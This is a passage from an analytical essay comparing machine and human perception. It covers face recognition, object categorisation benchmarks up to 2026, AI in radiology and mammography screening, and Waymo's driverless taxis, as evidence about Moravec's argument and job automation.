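In two years, algorithms went from the level of a typical student to slightly above that of a typical examiner. The lead over examiners was narrow. The test had 12 same-person pairs and 8 different-person pairs, which allow only 96 comparisons between one kind and the other, so the gap between 0.96 and 0.93 amounts to about three comparisons. Individuals also varied a great deal. 35% of the examiners scored higher than the best algorithm, and some members of every group except the students made no errors.

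Adding a human examiner still improved the best algorithm's accuracy. When Phillips and colleagues averaged one examiner's ratings with the algorithm's scores, the median accuracy was a perfect 1.0, higher than for two examiners together. Without an algorithm, it took four examiners to reach the same median. The researchers infer that people and algorithms make different mistakes, since averaging helps most when the mistakes differ.

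### Results since 2018

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms from developers around the world on photographs that the developers never see. Its staff describe the results in a 2024 presentation (Grother, Ngan and Watson, in *State of the Art in Biometrics*). At a threshold that allowed one false match in a million comparisons, Rank One Computing's 2017 algorithm failed to match 28% of pairs of photographs of the same person. The company's 2023 algorithm failed on less than 0.2%, an error rate at least 140 times lower.

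The presentation also compares algorithms on two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart. One of the 2014 algorithms scored the pair so low that any threshold accepting it as a match would also have accepted 48% of pairs of strangers. Algorithms from 2021 and 2022 gave the pair scores that fewer than one pair of strangers in a million would reach.

Progress on the easier tests has since slowed. Klare (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, used NIST's tables to compare the ten best algorithms from the previous three years with the ten best older ones. Accuracy on police mugshots had hardly changed. Errors had fallen by a factor of about 1.5 when algorithms compared visa photographs with border photographs, and by more than three when a face was turned at least 45 degrees from the camera. Klare suggests that the remaining mugshot errors may involve identical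 twins, unusable pictures or mistakes in the labels, which a better algorithm can do little about. This is plausible, although he works for Rank One, now called ROC, and so has a reason to present the mugshot test as nearly solved.

By March 2026, developers had submitted more than 350 algorithms to NIST's test of one-to-one matching. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that a newcomer in 112th place had a false non-match rate of 0.0108 on border photographs, rejecting about one genuine pair in 93, at a false match rate of one in a million. *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reports that the gaps between developers in searches of large databases were narrowing by August.

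NIST doesn't run these tests on people, and doing so would be hard because measuring a false match rate of one in a million takes many millions of comparisons. The examiners in the 2018 study agreed to do only 20 in three months. The exact size of the algorithms' lead is therefore unknown, but the 2017 algorithms were already as accurate as examiners, and algorithms' error rates have fallen a lot since.

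### Whether specialisation needs evolution

Machines reached this level without anyone copying the fusiform face area, but one experiment suggests they may form something like it anyway. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (2022), Dobs and colleagues trained one network to recognise both individual faces and categories of object, without reserving any part of it for faces. After training, the early layers served both tasks, but the later layers had largely split into separate parts for faces and objects. Disabling the units that mattered most for faces hurt face recognition much more than object recognition, and disabling those that mattered most for objects did the reverse.

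"We didn't build anything face-ish into our network," the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, said in MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*. She thinks the brain has a separate face system because separation is the best solution to the problem. If so, a face area is weak evidence that natural selection produced one directly, since learning to recognize both faces and objects can be enough to create it.

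Other studies support the same conclusion. Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks*, found that networks trained on faces develop many of the classic quirks of human face perception. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, studied the human tendency to see faces in clouds and electrical sockets, and linked it to training on both faces and objects. Song, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, found units that respond selectively to faces in a network with random weights. This suggests that some face selectivity needs neither evolution nor learning, though responding to faces falls far short of identifying them.

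None of this shows that the human face area develops in the same way. Dobs and colleagues chose the task and supplied the labelled faces, which a baby doesn't get. Evolution may have supplied a substitute. Behrmann and Avidan describe a theory in which newborns' preference for faces keeps faces in view, and the developing cortex learns from them. They also note that some researchers think cortical face circuits already work at birth.

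If the theory is right, the evolved program for recognising faces is short, and most of the skill is learned from experience. The skill could then be very old without containing much design for engineers to copy, which is a serious problem for the argument from evolved skills.

### Where machines still fail

Error rates differ between demographic groups, and Grother and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error with different causes. False non-matches are more common for women and people of African descent, partly because cameras often underexpose dark skin and lose detail. For one leading American algorithm, the false non-match rate ranged from 0.16% to 0.54% depending on country of birth. False match rates differ much more, by up to a factor of a thousand between groups, and the differences persist even with excellent photographs. These rates are higher for women, the elderly, and people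 from East Asia, South Asia and Africa. Training data seems to be a large part of the cause, since some Chinese-developed algorithms have their lowest false match rates on East Asian faces. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that demographic gaps were still present in NIST's September 2026 results.

Poor images are less of an obstacle than they used to be. NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, a search often ranked the right person first but with a score too weak to distinguish from a false match, so a person had to decide. *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, 2026) reports tests of newer algorithms in which photographs with poor quality scores often matched anyway. Aging is still a difficulty, especially for teenagers, whose faces can change a great deal in ten years.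 Siblings are also hard to tell apart, and two leading algorithms matched photographs of a NIST scientist and her sister with high confidence.

Phillips and colleagues tested unfamiliar faces, while natural selection presumably acted mainly on recognising relatives, allies and rivals. People are far better at recognising faces they know, and can often identify a friend from a picture too blurred for them to identify a stranger. So the 2018 study shows that machines matched experts at a task that matters to the police and border guards, which is not quite the skill that evolved. Unfamiliar faces are still the right test for replacing paid work, because a passport officer rarely knows the traveller.

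### Where machines have taken over

Machines now do many routine identity checks alone. A phone unlocks when its owner looks at it, and Apple puts the chance that a random stranger could unlock one at about one in a million. Grother and colleagues describe airport gates in the United States where a camera identifies departing passengers, who can then board without paper documents. Klare calls comparing a selfie with an identity card a "massive use-case" across banking. Most people in these checks are who they say they are, and a failed check usually means a second attempt or a visit to a member of staff.

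People keep more of the work where a mistake can make someone lose their job or freedom. Uber, whose app checks drivers' selfies against their profile pictures, says people review the system's decisions before anyone loses their livelihood. Forensic examiners still train for two to four years, write detailed reports and testify in court.

Police searches usually return a list of candidates for a person to review, which can include weak matches. Police in New Jersey wrongly arrested Nijeer Parks. Grother and colleagues show that several algorithms ranked him first for the suspect's photograph, but with weak scores. A strict threshold would have rejected him. Wrongful arrests have continued. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes officers in Florida who treated such candidates as grounds for arrest when they should have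 treated them as leads.

Human review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the reviewer sees the strangers whom the algorithm rated most similar to the person in the photo. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports a test modelled on the work of passport officers who check an algorithm's list of candidates. Students got 46% right, forensic examiners 69% and super-recognisers 76%. People therefore keep this work more because someone has to be accountable for the decision than because they are good at it.

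### How long the skill held out

Research on computer face recognition began around 1964, when Woodrow Bledsoe and his colleagues had people mark the features on photographs by hand so that a computer could compare the measurements. By 2007, algorithms could beat people at matching fairly controlled photographs taken in different lighting, according to earlier work that Phillips and colleagues cite. DeepFace came close to people on news photographs in 2014, and an algorithm reached the level of forensic examiners in 2017. Engineers therefore needed about 50 years to come close to this evolved human skill, or 53 if the standard is a trained expert. Counting from the publication of *Mind Children* in 1988, they needed 26 to 29 years.

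The order fits Moravec's argument, since the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, some 20 years before machines matched face examiners. But serious work on computer chess began around 1950, so chess took nearly 50 years, about as long as face recognition. Moravec's argument doesn't explain why the times were so similar, since he thought perception was at least ten thousand times as old as abstract thought. Autor's account fits better, because researchers made slow progress with hand-written rules for decades, and machines then caught up within a few years once they had millions of labelled faces and enough computing power to learn from them.

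## Object categorisation

Object categorisation is the skill of telling what kind of thing is in view, such as a mug, a dog or a bus. It is difficult, although it feels effortless, because an eye or a camera records only the brightness and colour of points of light. Many of those values change when a mug is turned to hide its handle, moved from lamplight to a window, or half covered by a newspaper. An image of a bowl in the mug's original place and lighting may match the first image of the mug more closely than a later image of the same mug does. To categorise objects well, an animal or a machine has to ignore large differences within a category and detect small differences between categories.

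Many kinds of animals can categorise objects, so the skill probably evolved before face recognition. By Moravec's reasoning, machines should therefore have mastered it later.

### How widely animals share the skill

Herrnstein and Loveland first demonstrated object categorisation in an animal in 1964, when they trained pigeons to peck at photographs that contained people. *Contextual Congruency Effect in Natural Scene Categorization* describes later work, including a 1984 study in which researchers taught macaques to pick out pictures of people, monkeys or the letter A. The macaques applied what they had learned to pictures they had never seen, so they had not only memorised the training pictures.

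Soto and Wasserman (2014), in *Mechanisms of object recognition*, reviewed fifty years of work on pigeons and suggested that all vertebrates may share a core set of mechanisms for recognising objects. The ancestors of birds and people diverged about 300 million years ago, so a shared core would be at least that old. The face system that people may share with macaques could be as young as 25 million years. Soto and Wasserman think pigeons and people share, among other things, a way of learning in which the animal guesses, finds out whether it was wrong and adjusts. Engineers train neural networks in much the same way. If this is right, the ancient part of the skill is largely a learning method, and each animal has to learn categories such as mugs and dogs for itself.

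Other findings make object categorisation look less uniform. *Spontaneous object recognition* points out that a predator that seems to sort prey from other things may be using one simple cue, striking at anything of the right size and speed. Rats do well on some complex recognition tasks, but *The importance of contrast features in rat vision* cites an experiment in which they could not learn to tell a square from a rectangle by their proportions.

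Selection can also alter categories quickly. *The Evolution of Simplifying Heuristics in Visual Cognition* (Tibbetts, Harris and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments on female zebra finches, which prefer males with redder beaks. The females divide the range from orange to red into two categories, and they are about 25 percentage points better at telling two shades apart when the shades fall on opposite sides of the boundary. Bengalese finches, close relatives with no orange or red plumage or beaks, showed no such boundary. The general ability to categorise is very old, but some of the categories an animal uses may be recent.

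### The ImageNet challenge

The best-known test of object categorisation by machines is the ImageNet challenge, an annual competition that began in 2010. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), ImageNet contains over 14 million photographs in more than 20,000 categories, labelled by paid online workers. The competition used 1,000 of these categories and about 1.2 million training photographs, or about 1,200 per category. Each system named five categories for every new photograph, and the judges counted an error if the official label was not among them.

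The 2010 winner used hand-designed visual features and had an error rate of 28.2%. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won with an error rate of 16.4%, or 15.3% using extra training pictures. Its early layers apply small grids of weights, called filters, to every part of the picture, so a filter that responds to an edge does so wherever the edge falls. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns, and the last layer gives each category a score. The network learned its weights from the labelled photographs, so nobody had to write a rule for what a dog looks like. By 2014 all the leading entries used such networks, and the winner, Google's GoogLeNet, had an error rate of 6.7%.

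The human figure comes from Russakovsky and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. They built a web page that showed a photograph beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each. An untrained person found the task extremely hard, so the team relied on two people who practised first. One practised on 500 photographs, then labelled 1,500 more at about one a minute and got 5.1% wrong. People have quoted this figure ever since as the "human error rate on ImageNet". The other person practised on 100 photographs, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong.

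In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He et al., 2015) reported an error rate of 4.94%, the first published result below 5.1%. ResNet, a deeper network, won that year's competition with 3.57%.

| Who or what labelled the photographs | Year | Top-five error |
|---|---|---|
| Winner with hand-designed features | 2010 | 28.2% |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 16.4% |
| Person with less practice | 2014 | 12.0% |
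| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 6.7% |
| Person with more practice | 2014 | 5.1% |
| He and colleagues' network | February 2015 | 4.94% |
| ResNet | 2015 | 3.57% |
| SENet, the last winner | 2017 | 2.25% |

The February result of 4.94% is too close to the more practised person's error rate to show which was better, because with 1,500 photographs the 95% confidence interval for that person's rate runs from about 4.0% to 6.2%. ResNet's 3.57% is below that range, so by the end of 2015 a machine had beaten this person at this task, though not necessarily the best that people could do. On the 204 photographs that both people labelled, at least one of them was right on all but 2.4%, while GoogLeNet got 4.9% wrong.

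### What the comparison measured

Russakovsky and colleagues also examined each mistake. The more practised person made about 76, of which 28 were confusions between similar kinds, such as the more than 120 breeds of dog. Another 18 occurred because the person did not realise the right category was on the list, and four because the 13 examples were too few to show how much a category varies. These 50 mistakes come from not knowing the categories well enough, and have little to do with the ancient skill of seeing what kind of thing is there.

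Without mistakes on fine distinctions, the person's error rate would have been about 1.7%. Only seven of GoogLeNet's roughly 102 mistakes were on fine distinctions, and excluding them lowers its error rate to 6.3%. GoogLeNet had particular trouble with small or thin objects, photographs with colour filters, and drawings or toys of an object. None of the person's mistakes were due to an object being small or thin. If ResNet's mistakes had the same mixture as GoogLeNet's, its error rate on the same basis would have been about 3.3%, nearly twice the person's. The 2015 systems therefore probably beat the person because they were better at fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds.

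The labels were also less certain than the scores imply. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) asked people which labels suited each photograph, and for nearly 40% of the photographs they chose another label at least as often as the official one. Allowing five guesses reduces this problem but does not remove it. He and colleagues wrote that their result did not show that machine vision was better than human vision at recognising objects in general.

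### Fragments and distorted pictures

Two later experiments examined aspects of object recognition that ImageNet had not tested. *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision* (Ullman, Assif et al., 2016) measured how little of a picture people need to recognise what it shows. The researchers started with ten pictures of objects such as an eye, a ship and a horse, and showed fragments of them to more than 14,000 people online. For each fragment that more than half of the viewers could name, they made five slightly smaller ones, four by trimming the edges and one by lowering the resolution. They repeated this until none of the five was recognisable to half the viewers. Each person saw only one fragment of each picture, so nobody could rely on having seen a larger one.

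The smallest recognisable fragments were about 15 pixels across on average. A barely visible reduction to one of these fragments lowered the share of people who could name the object by an average of 71 percentage points. For the same reductions, the recognition rate of the computer models that Ullman and colleagues tested, which included a deep network, fell by only 14 points. Unlike the models, people could also point out the parts inside a tiny fragment. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the models lacked.

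The first of these findings has not held up well. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, noted that the original search had found the fragments at which people fail. When they searched for the smallest fragments that a network could recognise, its performance fell about as sharply as people's had. The sudden drop is therefore not unique to human vision, though people and networks seem to depend on different parts of the picture.

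Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, used distorted pictures instead. Ninety people made 85,120 judgements on 17 sets of pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and photographs with added noise or reduced contrast. They saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. The researchers gave the same pictures to networks that differed in design, training method and number of training images, which ranged from a million to a billion.

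Networks trained in the standard way on ImageNet made many more mistakes than people. *Do machines see like humans?* (Geirhos, 2022) reports that the amount of training data mattered more in closing this gap than the type of network, which the researchers had expected to matter most. Standard networks with very large training sets equalled or beat people on distortions they had not trained on, and began to make some of the same mistakes as people. The most humanlike networks were not especially like brains, and features that many researchers had thought essential, such as connections that feed signals back, were unnecessary.

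People saw each image for only a fifth of a second and might do better with longer. The largest networks were trained on a billion pictures from the web, which must include many sketches and silhouettes, so some of the distortions were probably less new to them than to the others. Even so, the experiment supports Kokotajlo's point that engineers need not copy evolution's design.

### Simple visual tests in 2026

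By 2026 researchers had largely moved on from testing whether machines could name common objects such as dogs, and were testing multimodal models, which are language models that also accept pictures. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) contains 388 questions based on children's textbooks and tests of visual development. Test-takers must, for example, find the odd one out in a set of near-identical drawings, the far end of a tangled line, or the shadow that belongs to a shape. Adults scored 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, about 20 points behind six-year-olds.

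Within six months, the gap between the best model and adults shrank from 44 points to less than four. In July, *Kimi K3* (Moonshot AI, 2026) reported 90.5% for Claude Fable 5, 88.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.7% for Moonshot's own model. These models could run Python code to enlarge or measure parts of a picture, so some of the gain may have come from better tools.

Systems often shrink a picture before the model processes it, which can erase detail needed to answer the question. This seems to explain part of the earlier failure. *ResVision* (2026) changed how four models resized and inspected the BabyVision pictures, and their average score rose from 42% to 78% on fine visual distinctions and from 40% to 68% on spatial questions. The average for following lines and paths rose only from 40% to 51%, so poor resolution does not explain all of the failure.

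*Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath et al., 2026) tested six leading models on 55 sets of visual tasks in September. The table compares the scores of GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model overall, with human scores from earlier work.

| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text in pictures | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Spatial reasoning across several views | 89.6 | 94.1 |
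| Fine visual distinctions | 86.1 | 96.5 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 98.9 |

Rasheed and colleagues deliberately chose hard tests on which models still had room to improve, which may explain why the gap in recognition looks so large for a skill that machines supposedly mastered in 2015. They took human scores only from the tests that reported them, so the human and model scores in the same row may not cover the same questions.

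*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) contains 2,876 questions that three people had each answered correctly. GPT-6 Astra did best of eight models, solving 65.6% of the questions in at least one of three attempts. It solved 27.5% of the counting questions. One picture contains 106 rings of a certain colour, and the model's three answers were 56, 78 and 121. In another, people can make out a panda in a pattern of zigzag stripes. In an earlier round of testing, GPT-6 Astra answered "cat" twice and "tiger" once for this picture.

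These scores provide little evidence of how often models fail in everyday use. Su and colleagues dropped questions that people got wrong and then those that were too easy for models, which produces a gap even when people and models are equally accurate. Suppose a person and a model each answer 95% of 10,000 questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. The person gets 9,500 right, and the model fails on 475 of those. On a test of only those 475 questions, the person would score 100% and the model zero. Su and colleagues filtered less severely, and they do not claim to measure everyday error.

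The scores by question type are more useful than the total. Identifying what kind of thing is in a picture is now among the easier parts of the test. GPT-6 Astra solved 90% of the basic recognition questions, although there are probably only about ten of them, since every model's percentage score on that group is a multiple of ten. Most of the remaining errors involve counting, reading odd or misspelled text exactly, and judging which way something faces.

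Human data for these comparisons are still limited. *KidVis* (2026) bases its score of 95.3 for six- and seven-year-olds on three children. Wrong labels also remain a problem, because some apparent machine errors are disagreements with incorrect labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the pictures in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of photographs that image classifiers get wrong, are mislabelled, though much of that estimate depends on one annotator.

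### What a child sees and what a model sees

A defender of the evolutionary argument can accept all these scores and point to the amount of training data behind them. A toddler can learn "giraffe" from a picture book, whereas ImageNet supplied about 1,200 photographs per category. Recent models need far more data. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes training on about 15 trillion tokens (small pieces of text or pictures). On this view, evolution has already done most of a child's training, and engineers have to use data to make up for the lack of that head start in models.

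The comparison is less lopsided if it includes everything a child sees. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has had about 13,000 hours, or 47 million seconds, of visual experience by the age of three. People move their eyes roughly three times a second, so the child has made about 140 million glances, more than a hundred times the number of training photographs in the ImageNet challenge. Most of those glances fall on the same few rooms and faces, and very few come with labels. But the child sees objects continuously, so it can watch a mug as it turns, and can pick the mug up to see the other side.

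Researchers can test how much this experience teaches without help from evolution by giving it to a network that starts with random weights. SAYCam is a collection of 472 hours of video from cameras that infants wore (Li, 2025). In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network on one child's recordings, including 61 hours of video with speech, which is less than 1% of a three-year-old's waking life. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, the network chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

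The experiment's score of 62% on common objects is modest, so evolution may still have supplied something important, such as good learning rules, a habit of looking at things that move, or rough wiring for edges and shapes. It probably did not supply the categories themselves, since some of them, such as buses, did not exist when our brains evolved, and the genome has limited room for such detail. The evolutionary reply therefore seems to partly explain why children need so few labels.

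A child's head start matters much less for a forecast. Developers have been able to get the extra data that machines need for pictures of objects, so the head start would delay machines only where data is scarce, as it is for folding laundry.

### Whether age predicted difficulty

The usual milestones did not come in the order that Moravec's argument predicts. Machines came close to ordinary people at matching faces in 2014, passed the human figure on ImageNet in 2015 and reached the level of forensic face examiners in 2017. Object categorisation may be twelve times as old as the primate face system, yet machines reached its milestone between the two face milestones. Autor's account and the computing-power account both fit this timing better, as Autor's did for faces.

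The best defence of the argument is the fair complaint that ImageNet was too easy a milestone, because it rewarded knowledge of dog breeds and used fairly clear photographs. Machines caught up on distorted pictures around 2021, which would put objects after faces, as predicted. However, face recognition has also had harder standards since 2017, so a defender who uses a harder standard for objects has to use one for faces too.

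The failures that remain in 2026 do not match the age of the skill either. Reading is a recent invention, and GPT-6 Astra reads text in pictures as well as people do, which fits Moravec's argument. But counting 106 rings exactly is also a recent invention, since it needs number words or something like them, and Su and colleagues found the lowest scores in counting. Microscopy dates only from about 1600, yet Rasheed and colleagues found their widest gap between models and people in microscopy and pathology, where GPT-6 Astra scored 23.8 and people scored 82.0.

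## Radiology and driving: from matching perception to replacing workers

Matching people on a test is different from taking over their work. Radiologists and taxi drivers both depend on their eyes, and companies have spent heavily for more than a decade on machines to do their jobs.

### Hinton's forecast

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". His reason, quoted in The New Republic, was that it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten, or until 2026.

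The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, separates the forecast that AI would do the diagnostic task from the advice to stop training people. The advice also depends on how hospitals, patients and courts behave, which is outside a computer scientist's expertise.

The advice turned out badly. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 posts, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, gives a lower figure for average pay in 2025, $520,000, which is 48% more than in 2015. Most of that increase is inflation, since American consumer prices rose by about a third over the decade, but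 pay should have fallen if machines were making radiologists unnecessary.

The forecast about the task was more accurate. In 2017 researchers released CheXNet, a network trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, which detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, about three quarters of all medical AI devices it had cleared. Hinton has since said he was speaking only about image analysis. On that reading, he was right, and early, about many defined tasks, but wrong about the whole range of scans a radiologist reads.

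### A trial in breast screening

Breast screening suits AI unusually well because the task is to answer the same question about millions of similar images, but an earlier generation of software failed at it. The FDA approved computer-aided detection for mammograms (breast X-rays) in 1998, and by 2010 American clinics used it on about 74% of them. Mousa describes a study of 430,000 mammograms in which clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies but did not find more cancer.

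Modern systems have done much better in a large Swedish trial called MASAI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues describe the trial in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal in Sweden. In the other group, a program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

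The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening caught, and specificity is the share of healthy women it cleared.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

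Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI group and that radiologists did 44% less reading.

The 12% fall in interval cancers may be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers set out to show that AI was at most 20% worse, and they only just succeeded. The evidence for a gain in sensitivity is stronger, though if AI made no difference, a gap that large would still arise about three times in a hundred.

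A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the design could cut radiologists' reading work by at most about half, and it came close to that. This is good evidence that AI can replace the second reader, but the trial did not test removing the first. American clinics usually have only one reader, so the same design would save them very little work.

### Why radiologists kept their jobs

Most radiology models look for one finding in one kind of image, such as a rib fracture in a chest CT scan. A radiologist would need dozens of them to help with a whole day's work. Mousa reports that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of the scans Americans have. Developers have fewer labelled examples of the rarer scans, the same shortage that holds back robots folding laundry.

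Models' accuracy can also drop by as much as 20 percentage points on images from hospitals other than the ones they were trained on, which have different scanners and keep records differently. Among 2024 models whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from only one hospital. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. A defender of Moravec can fairly call these failures of perception, since people cope with a new scanner much more easily.

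Other obstacles would remain even if the models were perfect. Malpractice insurers often cover only scans that a licensed physician has reviewed, because one faulty program could harm many patients. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a physician does the final read. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disagrees, arguing that AI isn't ready. American employment figures can't settle the disagreement, because these rules would keep radiologists in work whether or not Katz is right.

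The liability barrier can be overcome for some tasks. The program IDx-DR checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes without a physician reading them. It rejects photographs that are too poor to judge, and its maker compensates clinics for harm from its errors if the clinics followed the instructions. But the program is only for adults who have not already been diagnosed with such damage, so its maker takes on liability for a very small part of medicine.

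Doctors also order more scans when reading them becomes cheaper. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital became 27% more productive with X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans within a year. In the United States, the number of scans per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, and Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs to the switch to digital images. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that radiology caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Some of this growth comes from an ageing population and wider insurance coverage, and would have happened without software.

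Finally, reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that staff radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. Some radiologists spend much more of their time reading scans. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist, used to read 150 to 200 imaging studies in a night shift, or one every three or four minutes if the shift lasted ten hours. A job like that is far more exposed to automation than the average radiologist's.

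### If a machine took over 40% of the hours

Suppose a group of hospitals employs 100 radiologists for 40 hours each, or 4,000 hours a week. Reading images takes 40% of those hours, and a machine takes over all of that work. The other duties still take 2,400 hours. If the number of scans stays the same, the group needs 2,400 / 40 = 60 radiologists, so 40 of the original 100 lose their jobs.

Now suppose the number of scans grows by a fraction *g*, and the other duties grow with it. The number of radiologists needed is

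100 × (1 − 0.4) × (1 + *g*).

| Growth in scans | Radiologists needed |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| 25%, like US caseloads from 2018 to early 2025 | 75 |
| 60%, like US scans per insured patient from 2000 to 2008 | 96 |
| 67% | 100 |
| 100% | 120 |

The number of scans would have to grow by 67% before the group needed all 100 radiologists again. At the recent American growth rate of about 3% a year, that would take 16 years. Growing demand could therefore protect jobs if the machine took over the reading gradually, over 16 years or more, but not if it took over all at once.

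The result is different if a physician has to check the machine's work. If checking takes half as long as reading did, the machine saves only 20% of the hours. A 25% increase in scans is then enough to keep all 100 radiologists employed (100 × 0.8 × 1.25 = 100). This is closer to what has happened so far, although real savings have probably been smaller, since only about half of American radiologists use AI.

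Driving can't be divided up in this way, because a taxi driver watches the road, decides what to do and steers all at the same time. A machine that did all of the watching would save no paid hours, since the driver would still have to sit in the car. Employment should therefore hardly change while the machines improve, and then fall quickly wherever they become good enough to replace the driver entirely.

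### Driverless taxis in 2026

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 American cities. It provided 15 million rides in 2025 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*), and by November 2026 it was providing more than half a million a week. The forecasting company FutureSearch counts 4,488 vehicles in that month's recall filings and about six million driverless miles a week.

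If a full-time driver makes 100 trips a week, half a million trips a week would take 5,000 drivers. This substitution is real but small, because Waymo accounts for about one in 10,000 of the more than three trillion miles Americans drive each year.

People also still do some of the work remotely. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses state data to show that remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in California between July and September, or about four times per 100 rides.

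Waymo's safety record looks good, though most of the comparisons with human drivers come from the company. In 2024 its researchers published results for its first 7.1 million driverless miles. The cars had 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, about 80% fewer than the 2.8 for human drivers in the same areas. The researchers calculated the human rate from police records and mileage estimates, then adjusted it upwards because people don't report every injury. Without the adjustment the gap would be smaller, but still large. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that the company's advantage has not shrunk as the service has grown.

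There is much less evidence on deaths. Fraga (2026) reports in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* that Waymo has passed 300 million driverless miles. American driving results in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate we would expect three or four deaths over Waymo's distance, and probably fewer on city streets. With so few expected deaths, we can't reliably distinguish an average driver from one who is twice as safe.

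California also publishes a count of all collisions, however minor, and Hubbard puts Waymo's rate at 6.0 per million miles between July and September. This rate is not comparable to the human figure of 2.8, which covers only crashes with injuries.

### What slowed driverless cars down

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the first big contest for autonomous vehicles in the Mojave Desert in March 2004. The best entry covered about seven miles of a 142-mile course. Five vehicles finished a similar contest in 2005, and six finished one in a mock city in 2007. Waymo began charging for rides near Phoenix in December 2018, usually with an employee at the wheel, and opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020. Paid service therefore began more than 14 years after the first contest, and public driverless service more than 16 years after it.

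The difficulty of perception probably explains much of the delay up to about 2015, when networks matched people at labelling photographs. Engineers also found ways around the problem. Laser scanners measure distances directly, whereas Moravec's robot had taken hours to cross a room because it worked out distances by comparing pictures its one camera took from several positions. Detailed maps showed the cars in advance where to expect lanes and traffic lights, which is a version of Autor's point that engineers can simplify a task's surroundings. In October 2015 Google sent a blind man through Austin, Texas, alone in one of its cars. The public couldn't take such a ride for another five years, and it is still unavailable in most cities.

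Much of this later delay comes from rare situations. If a situation occurs once every million miles, someone who drives 13,000 miles a year will encounter it about once in 77 years. Waymo's fleet now encounters it six times a week, so the company has to deal with problems that most drivers never see. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* lists recalls over flooded roads, stopped school buses, chains, gates, utility poles and towed vehicles.

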